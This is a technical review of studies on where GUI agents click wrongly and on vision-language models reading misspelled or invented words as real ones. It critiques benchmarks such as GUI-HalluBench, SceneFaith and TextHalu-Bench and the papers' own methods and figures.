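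Could a model's own confidence reveal whether it barely missed or chose the wrong thing? Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, tried to find out. They scattered unusual icons over Windows wallpapers, recorded where each one was, and asked two small open models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to find a particular icon. They sorted the answers into four groups:

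- correct, inside the target's box
- "biased", outside the box but within a set distance of it
- "misleading", within that distance of some other icon
- "confusion", near no icon at all

Biased answers made up a large part of the errors and confusion answers only a small part. But the sorting procedure checks the distance to the target first, so a click in the middle of a neighbouring icon counts as a near miss if the icon lies within the set distance. The same problem affects their figures for ShowUI-2B on ScreenSpot, the original version of ScreenSpot-V2. The model was right 75.9% of the time and within 0.05 of the target 84.5% of the time, so over a third of its misses were within that distance. In coordinates that run from 0 to 1, a vertical distance of 0.05 on the Flite screen is about 90 pixels, easily enough to reach from "Price alerts" to "Trip alerts".

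Tao and colleagues' confidence measure, the "peak sharpness score", relies on these models writing coordinates as digits. Before writing the 7 in "0.71", a model assigns a score to each digit from 0 to 9. If it has high confidence in one location, 7 should score highest, with 6 and 8 next, because they mean nearby positions. If 2 comes second, the model's confidence may be split between two locations. Tao and colleagues intended their measure to capture both the height of the peak and how smoothly the digit scores fall on each side.

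The published formula doesn't do this. It averages the steps between successive digits on each side of the peak, so the scores between the peak and the end digits, 0 and 9, cancel out. For a peak from 1 to 8, the formula reduces to m × (m − (a + b)/2), where m is the peak's score and a and b are the scores of 0 and 9. Whether 6 or 2 has the second-highest score makes no difference. A peak at 0 or 9 is scored with a separate formula that has a much lower maximum. If the scores add up to 1, a model that is certain of 7 gets 1, and one that is certain of 9 gets 0.22. The measure therefore mostly reflects how high the peak is, with a penalty for clicks near the edges of the screen.

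Even so, it separates the groups in two of the three models tested on ScreenSpot. That dataset labels only the target, so "other" includes both clicks on wrong elements and clicks on nothing.

| Average sharpness score | Correct | Near miss | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Confidence scores for ShowUI and UGround were about the same for near misses as for correct answers, or slightly lower, and clearly lower for other errors. That fits the idea that near misses come from imprecise aim. Scores for Qwen2-VL-7B, the only one of the three models not specially trained on interfaces, barely differed between these groups. Individual scores vary widely, with standard deviations of around 0.3 in most groups, so a low score on a single click is weak evidence that the click is wrong.

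Tao and colleagues then had each model click once, cropped the screenshot to 80% of its width and height around that click, and had the model click again. Average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 75.1% to 79.0% for ShowUI and from 77.7% to 79.1% for UGround. On phone icons, however, accuracy fell by 2.6 points for ShowUI and 5.6 for UGround. A crop this large leaves most distractors in view, so it can do little to prevent wrong choices. Cropping also made UGround more confident when it was wrong. The score for its "other" errors rose from 0.25 to 0.46, the same as for its near misses, so the measure no longer distinguished the two in that model.

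### Look-alikes and elements that aren't there

GUI-HalluBench, unlike these datasets, includes screens chosen because they contain a look-alike. In *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues built it from phone, web and desktop screens, with 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Chinese. About 40% of the questions are confusion tests, where the target is on the same screen as a similar element, such as "Tennis" beside "Table Tennis" or "Polyline" beside "Polyline Arrow". The other 60% ask for something that isn't on the screen, such as a bus ticket icon, and the model should say so.

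| | Confusion, English (%) | Confusion, Chinese (%) | Absent element, English (%) | Absent element, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 67.4 |
| Claude Computer Use | 48.1 | 45.5 | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8 | 50.4 | 41.1 | 38.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
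| Qwen3-VL-8B, retrained | 69.1 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 76.9 |

The three commercial systems date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The best open models did better than all three on the confusion tests but still failed about a third of the time. These failures include more than look-alike errors, because the score records only whether the model located the target. A badly drawn box counts the same as choosing "Table Tennis".

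The absent-element scores are flawed because the published prompt tells the model to output only a set of coordinates. A model that follows this literally will invent a location every time, and it can score a point only by declining, which breaks the instruction. Models trained to produce coordinates, such as UI-TARS-7B, did badly on absent elements, as Ferret-UI Lite did on OSWorld-G's refusal tasks.

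Zicheng Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one changes the prompt so that the model identifies every element on the screen before answering. It raised the average of the four scores by 1.5 to 2.6 points in each of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, because with about 400 confusion questions in each language, chance alone can move one of those scores by up to five points. However, all four models improved.

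The second remedy is retraining, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.0% to 73.0% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 63.2% to 69.1%. (Qwen's starting average is 68.0% in a chart in the same paper, but the four scores in the table average 66.0%.) The training mix included 10,000 examples of look-alikes and absent elements, 20,000 examples of listing the elements on a screen, and about 1.2 million examples from public datasets. The main results compare the retrained models only with the originals, so it's unclear how much the look-alike and absent-element examples contributed.

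The paper's larger claim is that these errors are caused by poor parsing, where parsing means listing every element on a screen with its position and meaning. Models that parse well tend to score well on the confusion and absent-element tests, but this is a correlation across about a dozen models, and a stronger model will usually be better at both. There are also large exceptions. CogAgent averaged 38.4% on parsing against GPT-4o's 20.2%, yet scored 40.4% on the other tests against GPT-4o's 57.2%. The retraining can't show whether better parsing reduces the errors, because it taught both skills at once. It raised Qwen's precision at parsing English screens from 28.6% to 58.4%, while the English confusion score rose by 6.9 points. A better test would be to train a model on parsing alone and check whether it then confuses fewer look-alikes.

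### Words the instruction only mentions

A model may click an element that doesn't look like the target because the instruction contains that element's name. Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) noticed in *Phi-Ground Tech Report* that when an instruction contained a word such as "keyword", their model tended to click that word on the screen. In their example, the correct target was the white input box beside the label, and clicking the label itself may do nothing.

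A 4-billion-parameter model failed on 951 of 1,534 ScreenSpot-Pro examples when given the original instructions. To trace the errors, researchers gave it more and more help. First, OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, used the screenshot to write a detailed description of what to click, such as "white rectangle". This fixed 292 failures, which is 19% of all the examples and 30.7% of the errors. Descriptions that o4-mini wrote after seeing the answer, and that people then corrected, fixed another 236. Seven further rewrites fixed 88, and 335 failures remained.

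Miaosen Zhang and colleagues call the 292 errors "planning omissions". The number of clicks on mentioned words is at most 292 and probably lower, because the count includes every error that a fuller description fixed, such as when the original instruction named a function and the model didn't recognise its icon.

On UI-Vision, descriptions helped most when instructions located the target by its surroundings. With o4-mini's descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 7.6% to 20.5% on these instructions and from 36.8% to 44.2% on plain ones. Even with the descriptions, it still got about four in five positional instructions wrong. The same difficulty with position caused the drop of 27 to 56 points that Wang and colleagues measured in *GUI-Perturbed*.

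*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests 19 models, including newer commercial ones, on 497 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and reference element, but they specify different relations to it, so the target changes. For example, one might ask for the element above "Replace" and the other for the element below it. A model that always clicks the same spot can't get both right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.5%. People scored 96.9%, but that figure isn't comparable because they only had to choose between two marked boxes.

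Jahin and Parvez found that the click landed near the reference element in 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. Their definition is loose, because it covers any click outside the target that lands within one diagonal of the reference element, which is 108 pixels for a 100 × 40 pixel button. The target is often right next to the reference element, so these figures may include clicks that narrowly missed the target. They also report that each of these two models clicked in nearly the same place for both instructions in about a quarter of the pairs it failed, and they conclude that it ignored the relation. But they count two clicks as nearly the same if they are within 10% of the screenshot's shorter side, which is 108 pixels on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen and enough to span several toolbar icons.

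Most errors landed on neither the target nor its twin. These misses made up 60% to 92% of all predictions, depending on the relation. When the strongest models did hit one of the two elements, they nearly always hit the right one, so they rarely mistake above for below. On a subset of 185 human-checked examples, Opus 4.7 hit one of the two elements 62 times and was right 60 times, and GPT-5 was right 54 times out of 57.

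Image size may explain part of this. Targets in the real screenshots typically covered 0.05% of the image, and Jahin and Parvez shrank every image to at most 1,500 pixels on its longer side. On a widescreen image of that size, such a target is about 25 pixels across. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 missed both elements on 88% of the real screenshots. Jahin and Parvez queried the commercial models in May 2026. Newer models, or the same models given larger images, may do better. The other studies of wrong clicks tested mostly small open models, so there is still little data on how often today's strongest models click a distractor.

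Numbering the two possible elements and asking the model for a number removes the need to aim. With this change, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, which again suggests that it could interpret the relation. Opus 4.7's score rose only from 31% to 40%, which wasn't statistically significant. Guessing between the two elements would give 50%, so Opus's low score more likely reflects a problem with how it answered in this format than a failure to understand the instruction. A real agent wouldn't get this help, because someone would first have to narrow the screen down to two elements, one of them correct.

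## Reading misspelled or invented words as real words

*Ferret-UI* (You et al.) reports that its model tended to output actual words instead of working out the characters on the screen. This typically happened with brand names invented by spelling a word the way it sounds. An imaginary travel app called Flite would be an example, since its name sounds like "flight".

*OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had found the same tendency in general-purpose models. It tested models on 3,000 images of ordinary words and on the same words with their letters shuffled. Shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of 57 percentage points across eight models, but by only 4.6 points for the best specialised text recogniser. One model read "Message" correctly but failed on "egaesMs". The models clearly relied on familiar words, but the test doesn't measure how often they misread shuffled words as real ones,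 because it counted every wrong answer, including answers that weren't words. Shuffled words are also stranger than "Flite", which follows normal English spelling patterns.

### Where the error begins and ends

Reading "Flite" as "Flight" is a valid-word error, but reading it as "Fiite" is an ordinary misreading, because "Fiite" isn't a word. "Flight" would be a deliberate correction if the user had asked the model to fix the spelling, and a guess if a notification covered the last three letters.

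Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, make a similar distinction for scanned documents. They call a plausible word a hallucination if the image doesn't support it, but count a faded "e" read as "c" as a recognition error. The model's answer alone may not show which kind of error occurred. A model that reads "Flite" as "Elite" may have favoured the real word or simply mistaken the F for an E. A tester could show the model both words in the same type and count how often it mistakes each for the other. If most of the errors turn "Flite" into "Elite", the likely cause is the language prior, the model's expectation of which words are likely. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) also attributes failures on meaningless words to this prior.

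Some cases are harder to classify:

| On the screen | Model's answer | Valid-word error? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name "Flite" | "Flight" | Yes |
| Username "jonh_rivers" | "john_rivers" | Yes, if names count as words |
| File name "reciept_may.pdf" | "receipt_may.pdf" | Yes |
| Web address "exampie.com" | "example.com" | Yes, but perhaps only through a misread letter |
| Menu item "Setings" | "Settings" | Depends on what the user asked for |

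*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) points out that many valid names, codes and company terms are missing from dictionaries, so a dictionary check can't settle these cases. A better test for a username is whether the model replaced it with a more familiar string. A misspelling in a file name is part of the name, so if the model corrects it to "receipt_may.pdf", the new name refers to the wrong file or to none.

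The definition also excludes some errors that cause the same problems. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports that an OCR model changed the event name "payment.completed" to "payment.completes". This isn't a valid-word error because the original consisted of real words, but software looking for that event wouldn't find it.

In the web address, "i" and "l" differ by only a few pixels, so the model may have misread a letter. But a model can also rewrite text without misreading it. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes a language model that, while correcting OCR output, rewrote codes and a web address as if they were unknown words. It worked from text, so unclear pixels can't explain the changes. In contrast, a Cyrillic "а" in a web address can look identical to the Latin letter, and then no model working from pixels alone could tell them apart.

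Reading the menu item "Setings" as "Settings" is wrong if the user asks for the exact label, but sensible if the user asks the agent to open the settings.

### Documents with altered words

The most direct measurements come from researchers at Amazon. Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, used 1,706 documents, 891 of them from the research archive arXiv and 815 from the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept one version of each document unchanged and made three others by altering some of the words with four or more letters. The paper's example is "standard":

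- random letters: "xkpmewqi"
- scrambled letters, with the first and last in place: "sdanartd"
- look-alike letters: "stsnbard"

On average, the researchers altered 167 of the 1,361 words in an arXiv document and 56 of the 697 in a GitHub document. They turned each version into page images and used its altered text as the correct answer. The prompt didn't mention misspellings. It asked for the page in Markdown, a simple text format, and told the model to add nothing that wasn't in the document.

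The word score is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are right with the share of the document's words that the model found. The character score is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the correct text. The table shows how many points each system lost on the altered arXiv documents compared with the unchanged versions. The last two columns show how often a system gave the original word when it misread an altered one.

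| System | Word score lost, scrambled | Word score lost, look-alike | Character score lost, look-alike | Errors restoring the original, scrambled (%) | Errors restoring the original, look-alike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 11.4 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 54 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 6.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 69 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 45 | 38 |
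| MinerU2.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 18 | 50 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 33 | 63 |
| GLM-OCR | none | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25 | 66 |
| Tesseract | none | 0.2 | none | 0 | 15 |

The two Qwen models are general-purpose, the next four specialise in OCR, and Tesseract is a conventional OCR program. On unchanged arXiv documents, the large Qwen model had a word score of 92.6% and Tesseract 89.0%. With look-alike letters, the Qwen model's score fell to 80.2%, while Tesseract's fell only to 88.8%. The specialised models varied widely, and DeepSeek-OCR 2 lost more on scrambled words than the large Qwen model did. The pattern was similar on the GitHub documents, which had a smaller share of altered words, but most losses were smaller.

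Word scores fall further than character scores because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If a model writes "standard" for "stsnbard", it gets the word wrong but six of the eight letters right. In a passage of 100 eight-letter words, ten such errors would lower word accuracy by 10 points but character accuracy by only about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that models correct words. However, an ordinary misreading such as "stsnbord" produces the same kind of gap, so the last two columns are better evidence of correction.

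Those columns give shares of errors, not of all altered words. Tesseract's 0% means that none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original. The paper's text interprets it as meaning that Tesseract read every scrambled word correctly, but the figure doesn't show that. The remaining errors may include other real words as well as misspelled ones, since the researchers didn't check. With random letters, models almost never restored the original, presumably because nothing of it remained to recognise.

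The larger Qwen model can lose less accuracy overall and still restore the original word in a larger share of its errors. Suppose each model reads 1,000 scrambled words. If the small model makes 300 errors and restores the original word in 54% of them, it restores 162 words. If the large model makes 170 errors and restores the original in 69% of them, it restores 117. With look-alike letters, the two models' accuracy losses are close enough that the large one may restore at least as many words as the small one.

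When letters were replaced with look-alikes, Tesseract restored the original word 15% of the time. Lee and colleagues regard conventional OCR as having essentially no language prior, so Tesseract probably misread the look-alikes as the letters they had replaced. Vision-language models probably restored some words for the same reason, which makes Tesseract's rate a useful baseline.

### How many altered words become real ones

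Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) expanded the work in a second paper with the same title. They tested 15 systems on 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered. On English pages, the word error rate rose by at most 0.7 points for the two conventional OCR programs. It rose more for most general-purpose models, by up to 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B, but by no more than 0.23 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini result counts against the first paper's suggestion that rewriting is a fundamental feature of vision-language models.

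The second paper also reports each system's error rate on the altered words. Multiplying that rate by the share of errors that restored the original word gives a rough estimate of how often each system turned altered words back into real ones.

| Scrambled words on English pages | Misread (%) | Errors restoring the original (%) | Estimated share of words restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
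| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0 | 31 | 1.2 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8 | 59 | 2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4 | 46 | 4.8 |

In another experiment, closer to a referring task, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page in yellow and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with only that word. It copied 96.4% of unaltered words exactly, but only 69.2% of scrambled words and 62.8% of words with look-alike letters. It replied with the original word for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters. About two thirds of its errors on altered words were small misreadings, within two character changes of the word on the page.

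The model restored 20 scrambled words, all with seven letters or fewer, and none of the 138 longer ones. Many brand names are short, but companies don't usually invent them by scrambling words, so these rates may not apply to names like "Flite".

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 4% of scrambled words when it transcribed whole pages but 31% when it read one highlighted word, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the whole-page test, errors on unaltered words also rose, from 0.4% to 2.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few altered words disrupt the reading of the rest of the page. But 7.3% of the words were altered, so if the model had misread 31% of those, they would account for over 2 points of the 3.3-point rise in its word error rate, and disruption would account for much less of it. The software that matched the model's words to the correct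 text may have assigned some errors to the wrong words.

In about 4% of the highlighted cases, the model gave an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo". The researchers think this happens when the alteration makes the word unreadable. But the model also gave an unrelated word for 2.8% of unaltered words, so most of these errors probably come from trouble finding the highlighted word. They are closer to nearby-text substitution than to valid-word errors.

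### Finding and correcting real spelling mistakes

A model can copy a misspelled word exactly without noticing the mistake. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) tested whether models do notice. Their benchmark, ReViCo, mixes web images containing real spelling mistakes in English or Chinese with images that have none. The models had to list each misspelled word with its correction, or report that there was no error.

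GPT-4o flagged 48.1% of the images with mistakes, and 98.7% of the images it flagged contained one. It fully corrected 26.4% of the faulty images. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 67.8% of the faulty images, but 30% of its flags were false alarms. In a smaller sample of 50 faulty images, people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o fully corrected 16. Newer models may do better.

A model could miss a misspelling because it read the word as the correct one (a valid-word error), or because it read the letters correctly but didn't notice the mistake. ReViCo's scores don't separate these causes. The benchmark also includes mistakes such as "quite" for "quiet", where the wrong word is a real word.

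Liang and Zhang then had models write out all the text in an image before checking it. The F1 score for correcting individual words rose from 33.1% to 45.0% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and from 36.5% to 44.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Claude's score rose by less than a point, the largest InternVL model's fell by almost a point, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 6.0% to 1.2%.

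The larger Qwen models' scores rose when they first wrote out the image's text, which suggests that their transcriptions preserved many misspellings. Routinely correcting the words would have erased the mistakes and should have lowered the scores. This is only an inference, because Liang and Zhang didn't score the transcriptions. Having the models summarise the image first instead raised the largest Qwen model's score by about as much, to 45.8%, so some of the benefit may come from doing any intermediate step before answering.

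### When correction helps and when it is a fault

A bias toward real words helps a model read text when the letters are hard to see. Gardella and colleagues tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages from Uruguayan dictatorship archives, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best conventional OCR program. The same bias may have helped Ferret-UI read the cut-off label that Apple's OCR software got wrong.

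But the archive models also corrected some of the original typists' misspellings, although the prompt told them to preserve the spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" as it was. In a patch with no readable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words instead of the marker for illegible text that the prompt asked for. The words differed between models, so they can hardly have come from the image.

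Correcting a misspelling is an error when the user needs the exact characters. The DAISY Consortium, in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, says that a model that quietly fixes a typo or a misspelled name is editing, not transcribing. The consortium works on accessible publishing, where readers may have no easy way to check the result against the original page. A model reading a screen can instead report a misspelled label as "Setings" and add that it probably means "Settings".

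Telling a model not to correct anything helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues warned two Qwen models that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and told them to copy everything exactly. Scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.04 points without these instructions and by 1.07 points with them, but the instructions also raised its error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Its error rate on scrambled pages therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. Using a larger model isn't a reliable remedy either. In two Qwen families, every larger version lost more accuracy on altered pages than the 2-billion-parameter version did.

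Another option is to run a separate OCR system first. On 150 real documents, Lee and colleagues compared models that looked for product codes directly in the page images with systems that ran OCR and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median F1 score was 68.6% for the direct models and 93.5% for the two-step systems. The comparison doesn't isolate reading ability, because the direct models were small and the two-step systems had Claude's help in finding the codes. The codes were also random strings, with no real word a model could mistake them for, so the result applies more to copying usernames and reference numbers than to valid-word errors.

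### The missing test on interfaces

All of these measurements come from documents, photographs or images of single words. No published test appears to measure how often models turn misspelled or invented words on an interface into real ones. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, puts misread labels in the same category as misread documents and misunderstood task states. For *MobileDreamer* (2026), three people marked each item of text that OCR had extracted from 300 screenshots as correct, misread or hallucinated, but these categories don't show whether a misread item became a real word. *ScreenProof* (2026) tests whether models can find visible faults on a screen, but the text faults it describes concern layout, such as crowded lines and words broken in the middle.

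The rates from documents may not apply to interfaces. A label such as "Flite" often has no sentence around it to suggest a more likely word, which could make the error rarer, but small type could make it more common. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by rendering the same screen with "Flite" and then with "Flight", asking for the exact label each time, and taking the correct answers from the app's own code. Using the code would avoid Ferret-UI's reliance on OCR software, which might make the same mistake.

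## Why models prefer real words to the letters shown

The usual explanation for valid-word errors is the language prior, which is how likely each word is before the model processes the image. The model's answer depends on both this prior and how well each word fits the image.

Suppose an app is called "Paynt" (the app and the numbers here are invented). The text is slightly blurred, so the image favours "Paynt" over "Paint" by only 4 to 1. But "Paint" is a common word, and the prior favours it by 20 to 1. The combined odds are therefore 20 to 4, which makes "Paint" more likely by 5 to 1. If the text is sharper and the image favours "Paynt" by 100 to 1, "Paynt" is more likely by 5 to 1. "Paynt" becomes the more likely reading once the image favours it by more than 20 to 1.

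At odds of 5 to 1, the wrong word, "Paint", has a probability of 83%. But if the developer has set the model to always write its most likely answer, it will write "Paint" every time, so asking again won't reveal the uncertainty.

Combining evidence like this is the best way to read unclear text if both sets of odds are right. But a prior learned from ordinary writing will be wrong for app names, where invented spellings are common. Models may also give the image too little weight, since clear print should favour the right letters by far more than 100 to 1. Models don't explicitly do this calculation, but if this account is right, they should rewrite more words when the letters are harder to see, when the real word is much likelier than the misspelling, and when the rest of the picture suggests the real word.

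### Misspelled signs

*When Semantics Mislead Vision* changed a "MOTEL" sign to "MMOTEL" and a "PULL" sign to "PULLa", but models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". The paper also introduces TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 samples from seven public datasets, with an emphasis on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some questions ask for the words in the image, and others are multiple choice, with wrong options that look like the correct answer or appear near it in the image. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 45.3, compared with 96.8 for people.

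That gap doesn't measure the language prior alone. The score also reflects missed words, hidden letters and text read from the wrong place. When the answer is a number, there is often no real word to substitute, and one of the seven datasets consists of licence plates.

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested newer models and counted substitutions separately. Their benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 generated images, each with a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. The prompt asked for only the text inside a red box and didn't mention misspellings. An answer counted as a substitution only if it was the conventional spelling.

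All 15 models rewrote some of the clear text. The rates ran from 8.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash to 58.5% for InternVL3-38B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12.2% and GPT-5.5 at 19.5%. The images were designed to provoke the error, so everyday rates should be lower.

The results fit all three predictions. Blurring the word made every model rewrite more often, raising the average rate from 26.4% to 36.9%. Cheng and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small text-only model, to score how much likelier each correct spelling was than its misspelling. Models rewrote 20.5% of the words in the fifth of the images with the smallest gap and 38.0% in the fifth with the largest. Once the researchers accounted for this gap, the likelihood of the real word on its own made no clear difference, which matches the "Paynt" example, where only the ratio between the two words' likelihoods matters. However, the gap correlates only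 weakly with rewriting (0.26), and DistilGPT2 is only a stand-in for the priors of the models tested.

To test the effect of the scene, the researchers turned everything outside the red box grey. In a separate test, they cropped the image to the word and enlarged it where needed.

| Misspellings rewritten as the real word (%) | Full image | Surroundings grey | Cropped to the word |
|---|---|---|---|
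| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 7.6 |

The grey version left the word's pixels, size and position unchanged, yet exact copying rose by 7 to 20 points. This means the image contained enough detail to read the word correctly in many of the failures.

Greying out the surroundings also removes clutter and other text, so the scene's meaning may explain only part of the improvement. In a stricter comparison, Cheng and colleagues placed identical patches of text in two kinds of scene, one suggesting the real word and the other suggesting a code to copy exactly. Across 11 models, the average rewriting rate was 11.2% in scenes that suggested the real word and 6.9% in scenes that suggested a code. Similarly, a paintbrush icon next to "Paynt" could make "Paint" a more likely answer.

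Models rewrote long words more often than short ones, changing 45.0% of words with ten or more letters and 14.3% of those with four or five. Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern with scrambled words, probably because scrambling displaces more letters in a long word, while a doubled or missing letter leaves most of it intact.

Some of these substitutions may be ordinary misreadings that happen to produce a real word. When the misspelling swapped a lowercase "l" and "i", as in "ieopard", models gave the real word 59.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for other swaps of similar-looking letters.

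### Looking for the cause inside the model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers and normally produces its output from the last one. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* examined at which layers the wrong word became more probable than the right one. For each wrong answer, the paper found the first token (a word or piece of a word) that differed from the correct answer. It then calculated, at every layer, how probable the wrong and right tokens would be if the model produced its answer from that layer. A layer's score was the wrong token's probability divided by the sum of the two. If the wrong token had a probability of 3% and the right one 1%, the score would be 0.75.

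Some middle layers were more likely to favour the right token, even though the final answer was wrong. This suggests that information about the actual letters had reached the language model but was overridden later. Reading tokens from middle layers is a rough method, however, because training prepares only the last layer to produce text.

The researchers also measured what share of each layer's attention to the image fell on the labelled text. Layers with more attention on the text tended to favour the wrong token less. The correlation was between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three datasets, and the researchers suggest the link is causal.

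The correlation alone is weak evidence of a cause. The analysis includes only wrong answers, so the last layers are almost certain to favour the wrong token. Anything else that changes steadily from early to late layers would therefore correlate with the score, even if it had no effect.

Their remedy is a better test because it changes what the model does. It has two parts and needs no retraining:

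- ZoomText estimates where the text is. It selects the 128 parts of the image that receive the most attention from the question, then discards those whose attention barely changes between the first and last layers.
- Grounded Layer Correction finds the layer with the most attention on that text and blends its output into the last layer's, with a weight of 10%.

The TextHalu-Bench score rose by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (from 48.3 to 53.8) and by 4.1 points for Mini-Monkey, a small model. LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 points, which the researchers attribute to its weak text reading. The weight has to stay small, because at 60% Qwen's score fell to 45.0, below its original 48.3.

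Most of the benefit seems to come from mixing in some earlier layer, perhaps because this weakens whatever the last layers add. Blending in a random layer raised Qwen's score to 53.1, only 0.7 points below its score with the selected layer, and a difference that small on 1,730 samples could easily be chance. If attention to the text were the cause, the choice of layer should matter a great deal.

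Lee and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-VL-4B and found that, in one late layer, a scrambled word received 1.93 times as much attention as the same word unscrambled. They conclude that the model detects the scrambling and that something other than attention determines whether it rewrites the word. But the 1.93 figure is an average over all the scrambled words, about 95% of which the model did not rewrite.

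They then divided the scrambled words into quarters by how close the model's internal state was to its state for the original word. The closest quarter contained 19 of the 20 rewritten words and also received the least attention. This fits the attention explanation, though 20 words is a small sample. Lee and colleagues instead propose that rewriting happens when an alteration barely shifts the internal state. But they measured this at the last layer, just before the model answers. A model about to write "standard" would be in much the same state as one that had seen "standard", so the close match may reflect the error rather than explain it.

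A more direct test of the language prior is to remove the image and check whether the wrong word is still probable. If it is, the prior is a good explanation for the error. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran this test on three models with printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than its confusions between similar letters did. Qwen3-VL-8B's whole-word substitutions depended more on the image, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, whole-word substitutions tended to depend less on the image in all three models. A wrong but real word may therefore come from the prior in one model and from a misread shape in another.

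Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried two methods, M3ID and VCD, that favour words whose probability rises when the image is present. These should help when the language prior causes the error. M3ID lowered the character error rates of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. VCD helped both models in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek.

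### Asking the model to look again

A simpler idea is to have the model check its work. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, a second prompt included the model's first answer and an instruction to examine the text again and correct the answer if necessary. This stepwise prompting raised the TextHalu-Bench score by only 0.3 points for Mini-Monkey and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

If a language prior causes the misreading, a second look at the same image may not correct it, because the image provides no new evidence about the letters and the same prior still applies. The prompt now also contains the wrong word, which may make the model even more likely to repeat it.

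Longer reasoning can make models rewrite misspelled words more often. In SceneFaith, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, rewrote 37.9% of the misspellings, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version. The gap was similar for the 32-billion-parameter model, but there was almost none for the largest. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning correctly included the printed "uher", then questioned it and ended with "usher". Such visible doubt was rare. Only seven of the reasoning records that ended in a real-word answer contained both spellings.

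Reasoning helps more when the task involves working something out. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of text. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6% with typed text to 30.7% with images, and its average answer shrank from 617 characters to 32. When the model transcribed the image and then solved the typed transcription, it scored 94.8%. It could read the questions but skipped the working when they came as images. The effect varied widely between models, and GPT-5.2 did about equally well in both formats.

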